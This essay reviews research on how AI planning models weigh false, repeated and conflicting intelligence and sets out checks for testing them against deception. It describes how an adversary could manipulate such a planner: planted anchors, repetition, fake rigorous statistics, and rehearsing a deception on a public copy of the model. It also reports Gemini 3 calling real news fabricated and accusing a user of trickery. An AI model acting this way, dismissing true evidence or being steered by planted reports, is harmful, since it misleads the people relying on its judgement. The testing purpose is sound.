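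Igoe and colleagues found the opposite fault, overreaction, in every model they tested. They compared how far each new result moved a model's odds with how far it should have moved them. Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning, changed its log odds by about eight times the correct amount, and the two leading models overreacted less. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models judge old London criminal trials. Large models came fairly close to Bayes' rule, though the order of the evidence made some difference. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found underreaction again in small models of up to eight billion parameters. Across 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item, the models' forecasts moved much less than those of human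 forecasters.

This disagreement is partly due to different models and tasks, and may also depend on whether the model can see its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. When the advice contradicted its first choice, Gemma switched 85% of the time if that choice was hidden and 39% if it was visible. With the choice hidden, contrary advice reduced Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify.

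This result matters for testing because a headquarters usually has the previous estimate in the file. The tester should present the same contrary report twice, once with the planner's earlier estimate in view and once without it. If the report changes the planner's answer much less when the earlier estimate is in view, the planner is holding to that estimate, and a deceiver who gets his story in early will benefit.

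A planner's confidence can also grow without any new reports. Someone who is 70% sure should not expect to be 80% sure after thinking it over, because then he should be 80% sure already. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this principle to test whether the starting beliefs of models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 predicted the direction in which their own reasoning would move them. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, higher starting beliefs went with larger upward changes. Without special instructions, the average slope was 0.075, which means that a belief that starts 40 points higher gains three points more at each step. The slope was almost the same, 0.072, when the instructions asked for critical thinking. The test can be run without knowing the right answer, which makes it practical for war plans.

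Anchoring is a related weakness, in which an arbitrary number pulls later estimates towards it. A planted figure for enemy strength might have this effect even after the staff has marked it as unreliable. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found mostly positive anchoring effects of widely varying size in six open models. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), reasoning reduced the effect more than any other remedy, but no remedy removed it. Stronger models are not reliably less susceptible. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models anchored less during price negotiations and another in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring despite instructions to ignore the number. Earlier work described in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026)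 found that models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while unconfident models followed it even when they had been right. A single planted number may therefore easily sway a planner that is unsure of its initial estimate.

Expectations also affect where a planner looks for evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on working out a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers by proposing examples. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess instead of ones that could refute it. Instructing them to try to refute the guess raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. If a planner with this habit directed reconnaissance, it would keep sending drones to the coast where it already expected the attack.

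### True news that arrived after training

A model may have to plan for a war that begins after its training data end. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it some hours later, the answer began "That didn't happen". Perplexity also denied it, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT was wrong partly because that version's training data ended in September 2024, and partly because it had not searched the web. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on 5 January, after a web search.

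Gemini 3 had a more serious problem. Its training data ran up to 2024, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy first tried it without an internet connection, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When he showed it news articles and images from 2025, it said they were fabricated and that he was trying to trick it, as he recounts in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It accepted the date only once it could search for itself. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when the model was asked to edit a newsletter about recent events, its reasoning treated them as fiction.

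Giving the planner current intelligence would correct ChatGPT's error but not Gemini's, because Gemini already had the evidence. A planner that made Gemini's error might dismiss a true report of a new missile or a new alliance as enemy disinformation. These are single incidents with chatbots, so they don't show how often a current model would do this. A tester can find out by adding true, recent facts to the briefing and checking whether the plan takes them into account.

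### Misleading a planner with accurate data

Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers, argue in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that armies can no longer count on hiding from satellites and drones. They want deceivers to let the enemy see accurate information and to shape how enemy commanders and AI systems interpret it. Their example is Hannibal's victory at Cannae in 216 BC. The Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army, including the weak troops in the centre. They attacked the centre, as he had expected, and his stronger troops closed in from both sides.

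The reasoning is sound up to a point. A true observation can mislead a planner that gives it the wrong likelihood ratio. For example, the Allies really did bomb the Calais area, and Rundstedt still drew the wrong conclusion from it. Accurate data also can't be exposed as forged. However, Askew and Salinas's other case, Fortitude, relied heavily on an invented army and lying agents, so it is weak evidence that accurate data would have been enough.

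The proposal also requires the deceiver to know how the planner will interpret what it sees. Hannibal had fought the Romans before and learned how they reacted. Against an AI planner, the deceiver would need a copy of the model or long experience of its decisions. The experiments on updating point to a further difficulty. A planner that gives too much weight to its prior will fit true observations into the deceiver's story, but one that overreacts to new evidence may abandon the story as soon as it sees one genuine sign of the real attack.

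Askew and Salinas also recommend flooding AI systems with false signals and unfamiliar data, so that commanders stop trusting them. This may work, but it is hard to combine with the first method, because a deceiver who has learned how a planner interprets evidence wants the enemy to keep trusting that planner. Flooding is closer to ambiguity-increasing deception, and it could make the staff rely on their own judgement again, which the deceiver may understand less well.

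The officers present no experiment with an AI system. A simple experiment would be to give a planner only true reports, selected to favour the wrong answer, and compare its plan with the one it makes from the full set of reports.

### The same model in many headquarters

In 1944 Rommel came to expect the landing in Normandy, while Rundstedt still expected it at Calais. Human staffs disagree because their officers have had different careers and read different things. Headquarters that use the same model share its priors and blind spots.

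Suppose a deception has a 30% chance of fooling each of five staffs. If their errors are independent, the chance that it fools all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five rely on identical copies of the planner and receive the same reports, the chance is close to 30%. The figure for a real army would lie in between, because headquarters receive different reports and officers check the output to different degrees. Agreement among the five would still be much weaker evidence than agreement among independent staffs.

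Using models from different companies may help less than expected. Igoe and colleagues found that when models departed from the experts' ranking of evidence by relevance, they tended to depart in the same direction. In one of the three fields, every model gave too much weight to the same type of indirect evidence. That result comes from biology, but models trained on much the same histories could easily share expectations about war.

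Operation Starkey failed partly because the German high command did not share Rundstedt's belief that a landing was coming. If both headquarters had used the same AI model and received the same reports, the high command might have believed it too. But if the model's owner finds a fault, they can correct it in every headquarters at once, which no army can do with its officers.

An enemy may be able to measure the same priors. If the planner runs on a model that anyone can buy or download, the enemy can give his own copy the same map thousands of times and rehearse his deception story on it. His copy would lack the owner's instructions, secret files and any further training, so his estimate could be far off. The owner can measure the error by running the procedure on both the public model and his own system. If the answers hardly differ, the enemy can estimate the planner's expectations well.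 The owner should also keep the results secret, since a deceiver could use them to choose a story.

### A planner that has read about Fortitude

Any large language model's training data almost certainly includes many accounts of Fortitude. This could help the model recognise a similar deception, such as a second army waiting opposite the most obvious port. But GPT-5-mini usually identified a fact as weakening its conclusion and then kept the conclusion anyway, so a model that can describe Patton's fictitious army might still be deceived by a similar one. Officers study Fortitude too, so knowing about it gives the planner little advantage over them.

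The knowledge can also do harm if the planner relies on it too heavily. Suppose the planner puts the probability of a landing at Calais at 70%, then sees a conspicuous build-up opposite the port. If it treats the build-up as evidence of a landing there, with a likelihood ratio of four, the probability rises to 90%. If it has learned from Fortitude that an enemy may stage such a build-up whatever he plans, it uses a ratio near one and stays at 70%. If it believes a conspicuous build-up is five times as likely before a feint as before a real landing, the probability drops to 32%. An attacker who intends to land at Calais then only has to make his preparations look like a copy of 1944. This double bluff works best on an inverter, a planner that takes every sign to mean its opposite.

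A model that has learned from military histories may overestimate how often a visible army is a fake, because those histories describe successful deceptions in far more detail than the ordinary build-ups that came before ordinary attacks.

A tester can check whether knowing about Operation Fortitude affects the planner by running one scenario in two versions with equally strong evidence. One version resembles 1944, with a narrow strait and a famous general in command of the waiting army. The other has an unremarkable general and a coast that nobody has written about. If the planner assigns the obvious target a clearly lower probability in the first version, its knowledge of Fortitude is making a double bluff easier.

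## Testing how the planner weighs false and conflicting reports

Suppose a planner puts the probability that Calais is the target at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to one, and then receives five reports that all name Calais. The sources name Calais two times in three when it is the target and one time in three when it isn't, so each report has a likelihood ratio of two. The planner's new probability should depend on where the reports came from.

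If five observers reached their conclusions separately, the planner should multiply all five ratios:

1.5 × 2⁵ = 1.5 × 32 = 48, and 48 ÷ 49 ≈ 98%

If all five reports repeat what one source said, they count as a single report:

1.5 × 2 = 3, and 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

The planner might also believe that the observers are separate but allow a 10% chance that the enemy controls the whole channel, as the British controlled Germany's spies in 1944. An enemy in control would make all five reports name Calais whatever his real target. The planner then has to add up the two ways in which five such reports could have reached it, through an honest channel or a controlled one:

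If Calais is the target: 0.9 × (2/3)⁵ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.119 + 0.100 = 0.219

If it isn't: 0.9 × (1/3)⁵ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.004 + 0.100 = 0.104

Together the five reports have a likelihood ratio of 0.219 ÷ 0.104 ≈ 2.1, barely higher than the ratio for a single report. The odds rise to 1.5 × 2.1 ≈ 3.2, a probability of 76%.

Such a small suspicion matters because honest sources would almost never all be wrong together. If the attack is coming somewhere else, five honest sources would all name Calais only once in 243 times, but sources under enemy control would do so every time. In that case, enemy control is about 27 times as likely as honest error to explain the reports, even if its initial probability was only 10%. Even a 1% suspicion lowers the estimate for Calais from 98% to 94%, which triples the planner's chance of being wrong.

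Sending more than three reports doesn't help the deceiver against a planner with the 10% suspicion. The planner's estimate peaks at about 80% after three unanimous reports, then falls to 63% after ten, because honest sources that are right two times in three would probably have disagreed with each other by then. A planner that simply multiplies the ratios becomes more confident with every report.

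### Conflicting reports in WARBENCH

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct published test of how AI models handle conflicting intelligence in military planning. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to remember. In each scenario, the model commands one side in a local engagement and must produce a detailed course of action. In January and February 2026 they tested nine models, from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro down to Llama-3.2-3B, which runs on a laptop. Each plan received a score between 0 and 1 for its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of its own troops.

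In one condition, the researchers then deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the sentences in the briefings. In another, they replaced the same percentages of the tactical data with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, scored 0.84 with an intact briefing, 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. It scored 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40% of the data, so the conflicting reports did more harm than the loss of 60% of the sentences. Llama-3.2-3B, which could hardly plan even with an intact briefing, fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

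A planner that recognised and discarded every false report would have been left with something like the briefing that had 40% missing, and should have scored about 0.74. The further drop of 0.26 is a rough measure of what Opus lost by not doing so, because the researchers deleted whole sentences in one condition but replaced individual data points in the other.

Li and colleagues read the plans and found that models tended to "arbitrarily select one intelligence thread" and ignore the contradiction. The models seldom compared the credibility of the sources or planned more cautiously. Faced with an ambiguity-increasing deception, a planner with this habit would commit to one beach where a human staff might hesitate. That could help the deceiver more than hesitation would, but the planner could also happen to choose the right beach.

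The scores have several weaknesses as evidence about strategic deception. The three AI models that did the scoring were also among the nine being tested. The researchers compared AI judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, but they report accuracy only for spotting breaches of the law of war, not for judging tactics. Bias in the judges could well have inflated some models' scores, but it is less likely to explain why one model's score fell by 0.36 from one condition to another.

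A bigger problem is that the researchers scattered the contradictions at random, whereas the false reports in Fortitude all supported one story. Scattered contradictions should be easier to notice, but they also damage many parts of a plan at once without pushing it in any particular direction. A coherent false story could instead produce a well-organised plan for the wrong coast, so the benchmark measures confusion better than deception.

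Li and colleagues also didn't test human staff, and officers given the same briefings might have done just as badly. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study. Letting models reason at length raised their scores by only 0.02 on average, but the researchers measured this with intact briefings, so it may help more when reports conflict.

### Knowing which source is better and using that knowledge

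A model that picks one account arbitrarily may fail to identify the more reliable source, or may identify it but not use that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested for these two faults separately in *What Counts as Evidence?*. They wrote 500 short fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree about a simple fact, such as where an item is or who has been assigned to a job. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. They asked 13 models which source had the better record and, in a separate session, which account the models would accept. Then they swapped the two records and asked again.

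Nearly all the larger models could name the better source, but the swap changed their choices by 0 to 100 percentage points. The researchers also varied how often a report appeared and whether two speakers relied on the same original evidence. The table gives results for five models, with effects in percentage points.

| Model | Named the better source | Swapping the records | Repeating one report | Giving two speakers separate evidence |
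|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | −23 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | −3 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 | 17 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 3 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | −7 | 20 |

Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, but Bayes' rule suggests one. A report from the better source has a likelihood ratio of 7/8 ÷ 1/8 = 7, while a report from a source that is right half the time adds no evidence. If nothing else in the scenario favours either account, the model should follow the better source every time, and swapping the records should reverse every choice. Only GPT-6 Sol did this. The records had almost no effect on GPT-5.4's choices, which depended heavily on whether two speakers had separate evidence.

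Repeating a report should not change a planner's choices, but it moved Claude Opus 4.7's by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points in the opposite direction, apparently away from the repeated report. Distrusting a repeated report is also a mistake if the repetition is innocent, such as when two headquarters forward the same message.

These profiles depend on how the tester sets up the question. Separate evidence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points in the comparison shown here, but by less than one point in another part of the same study. GPT-6 Sol also nearly always accepted the report of the later event. This is often sensible in war because units move, but it lets a deceiver override a true sighting by reporting a false one from a few hours later.

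The scenarios were set in places like warehouses and hotels, and their sources were mistaken rather than dishonest. Relying on a source's past record can backfire when the source is dishonest, because an enemy can earn a good record with true reports before sending the false one that matters, as MI5 did with Garbo.

The planner's owner can change how a model uses this information. When Zhang and colleagues restated each source's record and the other relevant facts before the decision, the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26. It reached 64 points when they put the facts in a structured list and added a rule for weighing them. The same treatment barely changed the effect of source records on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so an owner can't assume that it will work on his planner.

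### Official sources and repeated claims

The type of source also affects how much weight a model gives a report. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, building or event. When the tables named their sources, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. An enemy who can imitate an official source, or plant a report in one, would benefit from this preference.

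The models' preference for the government source reversed when the researchers set one government table against two identical tables from social media. Every model then favoured social media. The average shift was 34 points when different accounts had posted the two tables and 30 points when one account had posted both. It was only 6 points when the researchers named two accounts above a single table. The models were therefore responding mostly to seeing the table twice and hardly at all to the number of sources.

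Intelligence files contain many repeated reports, because one intercepted message may appear in a signals report, a daily summary and the next day's summary. Software can easily remove exact duplicates, but it has more trouble recognising a message that three officers have paraphrased. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced its effect, but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79%.

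Schuster and colleagues tested older models with up to 72 billion parameters and did not let them reason before answering. Most of the newer models in the study by Zhang and colleagues reacted much less to repetition, although Claude Opus 4.7 still shifted noticeably. This weakness has therefore probably shrunk but not disappeared.

The same experiments offer some evidence of the habit that Li and colleagues described. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and gave no sources for the two tables, eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10%, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question. An earlier study, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), found that conflicting evidence did not reliably reduce models' confidence.

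### Reports that look rigorous

The way a false report is written can also give it more weight. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four people or organisations estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers varied how it supported its figure. They measured its influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, to 1, where it matched the dissenter's estimate.

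A bare claim from the dissenter had little influence on the models. A plausible description of the method moved them most of the way towards the dissenter, and statistics moved them further, even when impossible. In one version, the dissenter reported a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400 (about two points would be normal). Across the models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the dissenter's influence was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

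Yet when Opus had to review the claim about the margin of error in isolation, it identified the flaw every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes noticed the problem in the group conversation. In one case it wrote that something seemed "off" about the figure but still decided to give the source significant weight.

Jargon from the wrong field had hardly more effect on the models than a bare claim, so technical language alone was not enough to persuade them. Their responses seem to have depended on whether the method suited the question, but not on whether the numbers were possible. A military equivalent would be an agent who describes a credible observation post and then gives a division's strength to the last man, which he could not have counted from there.

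Warnings had mixed effects. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically changed almost nothing. A checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus from 0.67 to 0.28, but also reduced that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. That term is too harsh for GPT-5.4, where the checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics by 0.22 and that of valid ones by only 0.04. However, a real staff would seldom know in advance which error to list.

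Models find flaws more easily when they review a claim in isolation, so an owner could have the planner review each report separately before combining them. But when given the review instructions, all six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. Such a review is useful only if the planner has to name a specific error that an officer can check.

### Whether models believe too readily

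People tend to believe what others tell them. Researchers measure this truth bias as the share of statements that a judge calls true, usually in a set where half are true. In early experiments, language models showed a much stronger truth bias than people. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) reports that people called 59 to 64% of statements true, while models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 called 67 to 99% true, depending on the prompt.

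Later results vary much more. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, asked eight models to judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. With a neutral question, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 called 57.5% of the reviews truthful, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, called 94.5% truthful. When the question warned that the review might be deceptive, o3's share fell to 49.5% and GPT-4.1's only to 93%. Reasoning did not always help, as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of the reviews truthful under the neutral question, compared with 60% for its ordinary model V3.

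Models can also be too suspicious. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), Michigan State University's account of another experiment, reports that AI judges recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of true statements. At those rates, judges given equal numbers of lies and true statements would call about 83% of all the statements lies. The same research found a truth bias when the statements were about friends instead of answers in an interrogation.

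The newest of these studies, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), collected 39,200 judgments from four models. The models called 58.3% of statements true, close to the human figures. Each prompt explained one of seven theories of lying. The share called true ranged from 32% to 88% depending on the theory, but accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%.

So current models are not clearly more trusting than people, and a sentence in the prompt can change how trusting they are without making them better at telling lies from truth. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found a similar pattern in smaller models. The wording of the prompt changed the direction of the bias, and larger models were not notably more accurate.

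Such verdicts are weak evidence. If half the statements were true, the averages in the study by Markowitz and Levine imply that the models accepted about 63% of the true ones and 54% of the lies. A verdict of "true" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 63 ÷ 54 ≈ 1.2, which would raise the probability that a statement is true from 50% to only 54%.

In these experiments, the models had to spot a lie from the text alone, which intelligence staffs rarely attempt. Markowitz and Levine point out that the models had no access to outside evidence or confessions, the best ways to detect a lie. A well-written false report may contain no clue at all, so a planner's owner learns more by testing how the planner compares reports with one another than by asking whether each one sounds true.

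### The checks to run

The tester needs a scenario with a known prior, such as the 60% for Calais, preferably with invented place names. He then changes one feature of the reports at a time. If he changed the source and the number of reports together, he couldn't tell which had affected the planner's answer. He should state in the briefing that the enemy controls none of the sources, so that every version has one correct answer.

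The table uses the prior and the likelihood ratio of two from the opening example, except where a source has a different record.

| Feature | What the tester compares | Correct estimates for Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One report from a source that is right 95% of the time, or from one that is right 55% of the time | 97% or 65% |
| Independence | Five reports from five observers, or five based on one observer's sighting | 98% or 75% |
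| Repetition | One report, or five copies of it | 75% in both |
| Coherence | Four independent reports that all name Calais, or two that name Calais and two that name another port | 96% or 60% |

The source check can follow *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), which described a source as accurate 95% or 55% of the time, according to independent checks, and presented its estimate in four wordings. The tester should also keep the accuracy record fixed and change only the type of source, for example from a government agency to an anonymous account. A planner that relies on the accuracy record should give the same estimate for both.

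For the independence check, the tester should ask the planner in a separate session whether the five reports share an origin. If the planner answers correctly but still gives 98%, it isn't using information it has, and restating the origins beside the reports may help. If it can't tell, the fault may lie in an earlier step. A summary such as "several sources report landing craft near Calais" no longer shows whether there were five observers or one. The tester should therefore run the original reports through the whole system and compare the result with the planner's response when it receives them directly.

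The repetition check needs both exact copies and paraphrases, since software may remove the exact copies before the planner sees them. The tester should also reverse the order of the reports, because in the study by Zhang and colleagues, changing only the order of the text moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points.

The coherence check most resembles a real deception, and it should cover the plan as well as the estimate. When the reports split evenly, the planner should return to 60% and recommend a plan that allows for both ports. If its plan allows for only one, it is showing the behavior Li and colleagues observed.

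The tester can then replace 40% of the reports in a larger briefing, once with scattered contradictions and once with a single false story, keeping the number of false reports and the records of their sources the same. This would fill the gap that WARBENCH leaves. The briefing should also include one true fact that the story can't explain, such as a storm that would keep the supposed landing craft in port. Models can miss such conflicts even in their own plans. In one WARBENCH scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed frightening rebels with a fake radio warning that attack helicopters were taking off, although it had noted that a dust storm was keeping the helicopters on the ground.

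## Checking whether the planner allows for an enemy who lies

In the checks described so far, the tester tells the planner that the enemy controls none of its sources. In war the enemy chooses much of what the planner sees, knowing that the planner will try to interpret it, so a planner that weighs honest reports perfectly can still lose.

Armies fool each other with messages that take few resources to send, but game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, seems to leave no room for such deception. Suppose that in a game of pure conflict, where one side loses whatever the other gains, the attacker can send a message without using any resources, such as a rumour about where he will land. If the defender gained by responding to the rumour, the attacker would lose, and would do better to send something uninformative. In any equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies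 in which no player gains by changing only his own, the message therefore carries no information and the defender ignores it. The economist Vincent Crawford proposed an explanation for why such messages work in practice in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001, final version 2003), using D-Day as his example.

### D-Day as a game

Crawford reduces the decision to a choice between two coasts. The Allies attack Calais or Normandy, the Germans defend one of them, and both sides choose at the same time. The Allies gain only if they land on the undefended coast. Landing at an undefended Normandy is worth 1 to them, and landing at an undefended Calais is worth a, which is more than 1 because a surprise landing there would be easier to exploit. The table gives the Allies' gain, which is also the Germans' loss.

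| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a is 1.5. A side that always made the same choice would lose to an opponent who knew it, so both sides have to randomise. Each must do so in proportions that leave the other side indifferent between the two coasts. If the Allies attack Calais with probability p, the Germans lose 1.5p on average by defending Normandy and 1 − p by defending Calais:

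1.5p = 1 − p, so p = 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40%

By the same calculation, the Germans defend Normandy 40% of the time. In general, the probability that the Germans defend Normandy and the probability that the Allies attack Calais are both 1 ÷ (1 + a). The Allies therefore attack Normandy 60% of the time and the Germans defend Calais 60% of the time, so the historical outcome happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The Allies gain 0.6 on average.

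The equilibrium is consistent with the historical outcome of D-Day, which at 36% is the most likely of the four, but it doesn't explain Fortitude. In the equilibrium, the Germans would have defended Calais just as often without any message, so the fake radio traffic would have been wasted effort. And if the Allies did expect a feint to work, they should have feinted at Normandy and attacked Calais, the more valuable target.

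### Believers, inverters and sophisticated players

Crawford explains this by proposing that some players follow simple rules. A defender who is a believer defends the coast named in the message, while an inverter assumes the message is a lie and defends the other one. An attacker who is a liar expects to meet a believer, so he announces Normandy and attacks Calais. A truth-teller expects to meet an inverter, so he announces Calais and attacks there. Both attack Calais because it is the more valuable coast and they are confident of fooling the defender.

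Sophisticated players know how common each type is and choose the best response to the whole mixture, which includes other sophisticated players. No player can see which type their opponent is.

Suppose 50% of attackers are liars, 30% are truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated. Among defenders, 50% are believers, 10% are inverters and 40% are sophisticated.

A sophisticated defender defends Calais whichever message he hears. If he hears "Normandy", he knows that a liar sent the message, so he defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", the sender is either a truth-teller or a sophisticated attacker. Even if every sophisticated attacker is really going to Normandy, 60% of the attackers who send this message are going to Calais. The defender would then lose 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 on average by defending Normandy, but only 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 by defending Calais.

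A sophisticated attacker can work this out. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais catches only the believers, for a gain of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Announcing Calais and attacking Normandy also catches the sophisticated defenders, for a gain of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so he feints at Calais and lands in Normandy, as the Allies did.

| Defender | Loss to a liar | Loss to a truth-teller | Loss to a sophisticated attacker | Average loss |
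|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Inverter | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Believers suffer most of the losses from deception. Sophisticated defenders also lose to sophisticated attackers, but they knowingly accept this because defending Calais stops the liars and truth-tellers, who are far more numerous.

With inverters still at 10%, the attacker does better to feint at Normandy and attack Calais once believers exceed 60% of defenders. Crawford, using a value of 1.4 for Calais and three believers to every inverter, found a similar threshold of 58% and thought that so many believers might be unrealistic. That judgement was about people, however, and an army whose headquarters all run the same credulous model could easily exceed the threshold.

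Now suppose that 70% of defenders are sophisticated, 20% are believers and 10% are inverters, while 70% of attackers are sophisticated, 20% are liars and 10% are truth-tellers. There are now enough sophisticated defenders to offset the others' mistakes. When the message is "Calais", the inverters go to Normandy, and enough sophisticated defenders join them to raise the share of defenders there from 10% to 40%. When the message is "Normandy", the believers go there, and sophisticated defenders raise the share from 20% to 40%. Whatever the attacker announces, he faces the equilibrium proportions and can't gain more than 0.6. Sophisticated attackers offset the liars and truth-tellers in the same way, so every defender, including the believers, loses 0.6 on average.

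Believers get this protection only because the attacker can't identify them. A believer whom the attacker has identified loses 1.5 every time. An AI planner is much easier to identify than a colonel if the attacker can test his own copy of the model.

The model is a weak account of the history. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) concedes that the real events were much more complex, and nobody has measured the shares of believers and inverters among generals. The model also assumes that the defender knows the message comes from the enemy, but the Germans thought Garbo's reports came from their own spy. A planner can reason about an enemy's motives for sending a report only if it first considers that the enemy may have sent it.

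### The double bluff at Huarong

A planner that assumes the opposite of whatever the enemy signals is no harder to exploit than one that believes the signals, once the enemy knows it does this. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) takes an example from *Three Kingdoms*, Luo Guanzhong's historical novel about wars in China around AD 200. The defeated general Cao Cao is fleeing from Kongming and can take either an easy main road or the rough Huarong road, where he sees campfires. He knows from military texts that "a show of force is best where you are weak", so he concludes that the fires are a bluff and the ambush is on the main road. He takes the Huarong road, where Kongming is waiting.

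This double bluff required no more from Kongming than an ordinary bluff would have. The story is fiction, so it illustrates the logic but doesn't show how often such a trick works.

Each further round of this reasoning reverses the defender's answer. He first believes the message. Then he realises that the enemy would lie to a believer, so he inverts it. Then he realises that the enemy would tell the truth to someone who inverts messages, so he believes it again. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri note that being too clever can do as much harm as not being clever enough. They suggest that the Germans may have ended up defending Calais because they inverted the message one time too many, although the simpler explanation, that they believed what they saw, fits the history better.

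If an owner finds that his planner is a believer, adding an instruction such as "the enemy is probably lying" could turn it into an inverter. In the lie-detection experiments by Markowitz and Levine, changing the prompt made models more or less trusting but hardly more accurate. A planner needs to reason about what the enemy gains from each message, rather than just distrust them all.

### Feints that cost troops

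Rumours and campfires take almost no resources, but many feints use real forces, and troops that threaten one coast can't fight on the other. Hendricks and McAfee (2006) model this kind of deception in *Feints*. In the simplest version, an attacker divides his force between two places, only one of which matters. The defender, whose force is the same size, receives one report naming the place that seems to hold more of the attacker's troops, and then divides his own. The attacker's advantage is the share of his force at the real target minus the share of the defender's force there.

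Because feints tie up troops, the defender can no longer ignore what he sees. If he did, the attacker would stop using troops for feints and send them all to the real target, and what the defender saw would then be worth acting on.

The results depend on how well the sensor's report reflects the division of troops. Hendricks and McAfee compare sensors to one that names a place with a probability equal to the share of troops there, so a place with 70% of the troops has a 70% chance of being named. They call a less informative sensor noisy and a more informative one revealing.

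With a noisy sensor, the attacker sends most of his troops to the real target and a few to the other place. A defender who cares only about his average result then does best to send everything to the place the report names. Suppose the attacker puts 80% of his troops at the real target and the report names it 60% of the time. His advantage is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If a better sensor names the real target 70% of the time, his advantage falls to 0.1. He can recover some of this loss, but not all of it, by dividing his troops differently. His advantage keeps shrinking as the noise decreases, and reaches zero at the dividing line.

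With a revealing sensor, a small feint no longer hides anything, so the attacker has to randomise. Sometimes he sends his whole army to the real target, and sometimes he sends less than half there and uses the rest as a feint. The defender can see where the larger force is but can't tell whether that is the real target.

From here on, better sensors help the attacker. He only needs the feint to look larger than the real attack, and with a perfect sensor, a single extra company is enough. If the sensor is less accurate, he must put far more troops into the feint to be sure it is reported as the larger attack.

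The next table applies Hendricks and McAfee's formulas to a defender who cares only about his average result. The two middle sensors are invented examples.

| Sensor | Share the defender should send to the place named | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Almost blind | 100% | 0.50 |
| On the dividing line | 100% | 0 |
| Names the feint 90% of the time when it has 65% of the troops | 86% | 0.14 |
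| Names the feint 95% of the time when it has 55% of the troops | 79% | 0.21 |
| Perfect | 75% | 0.25 |

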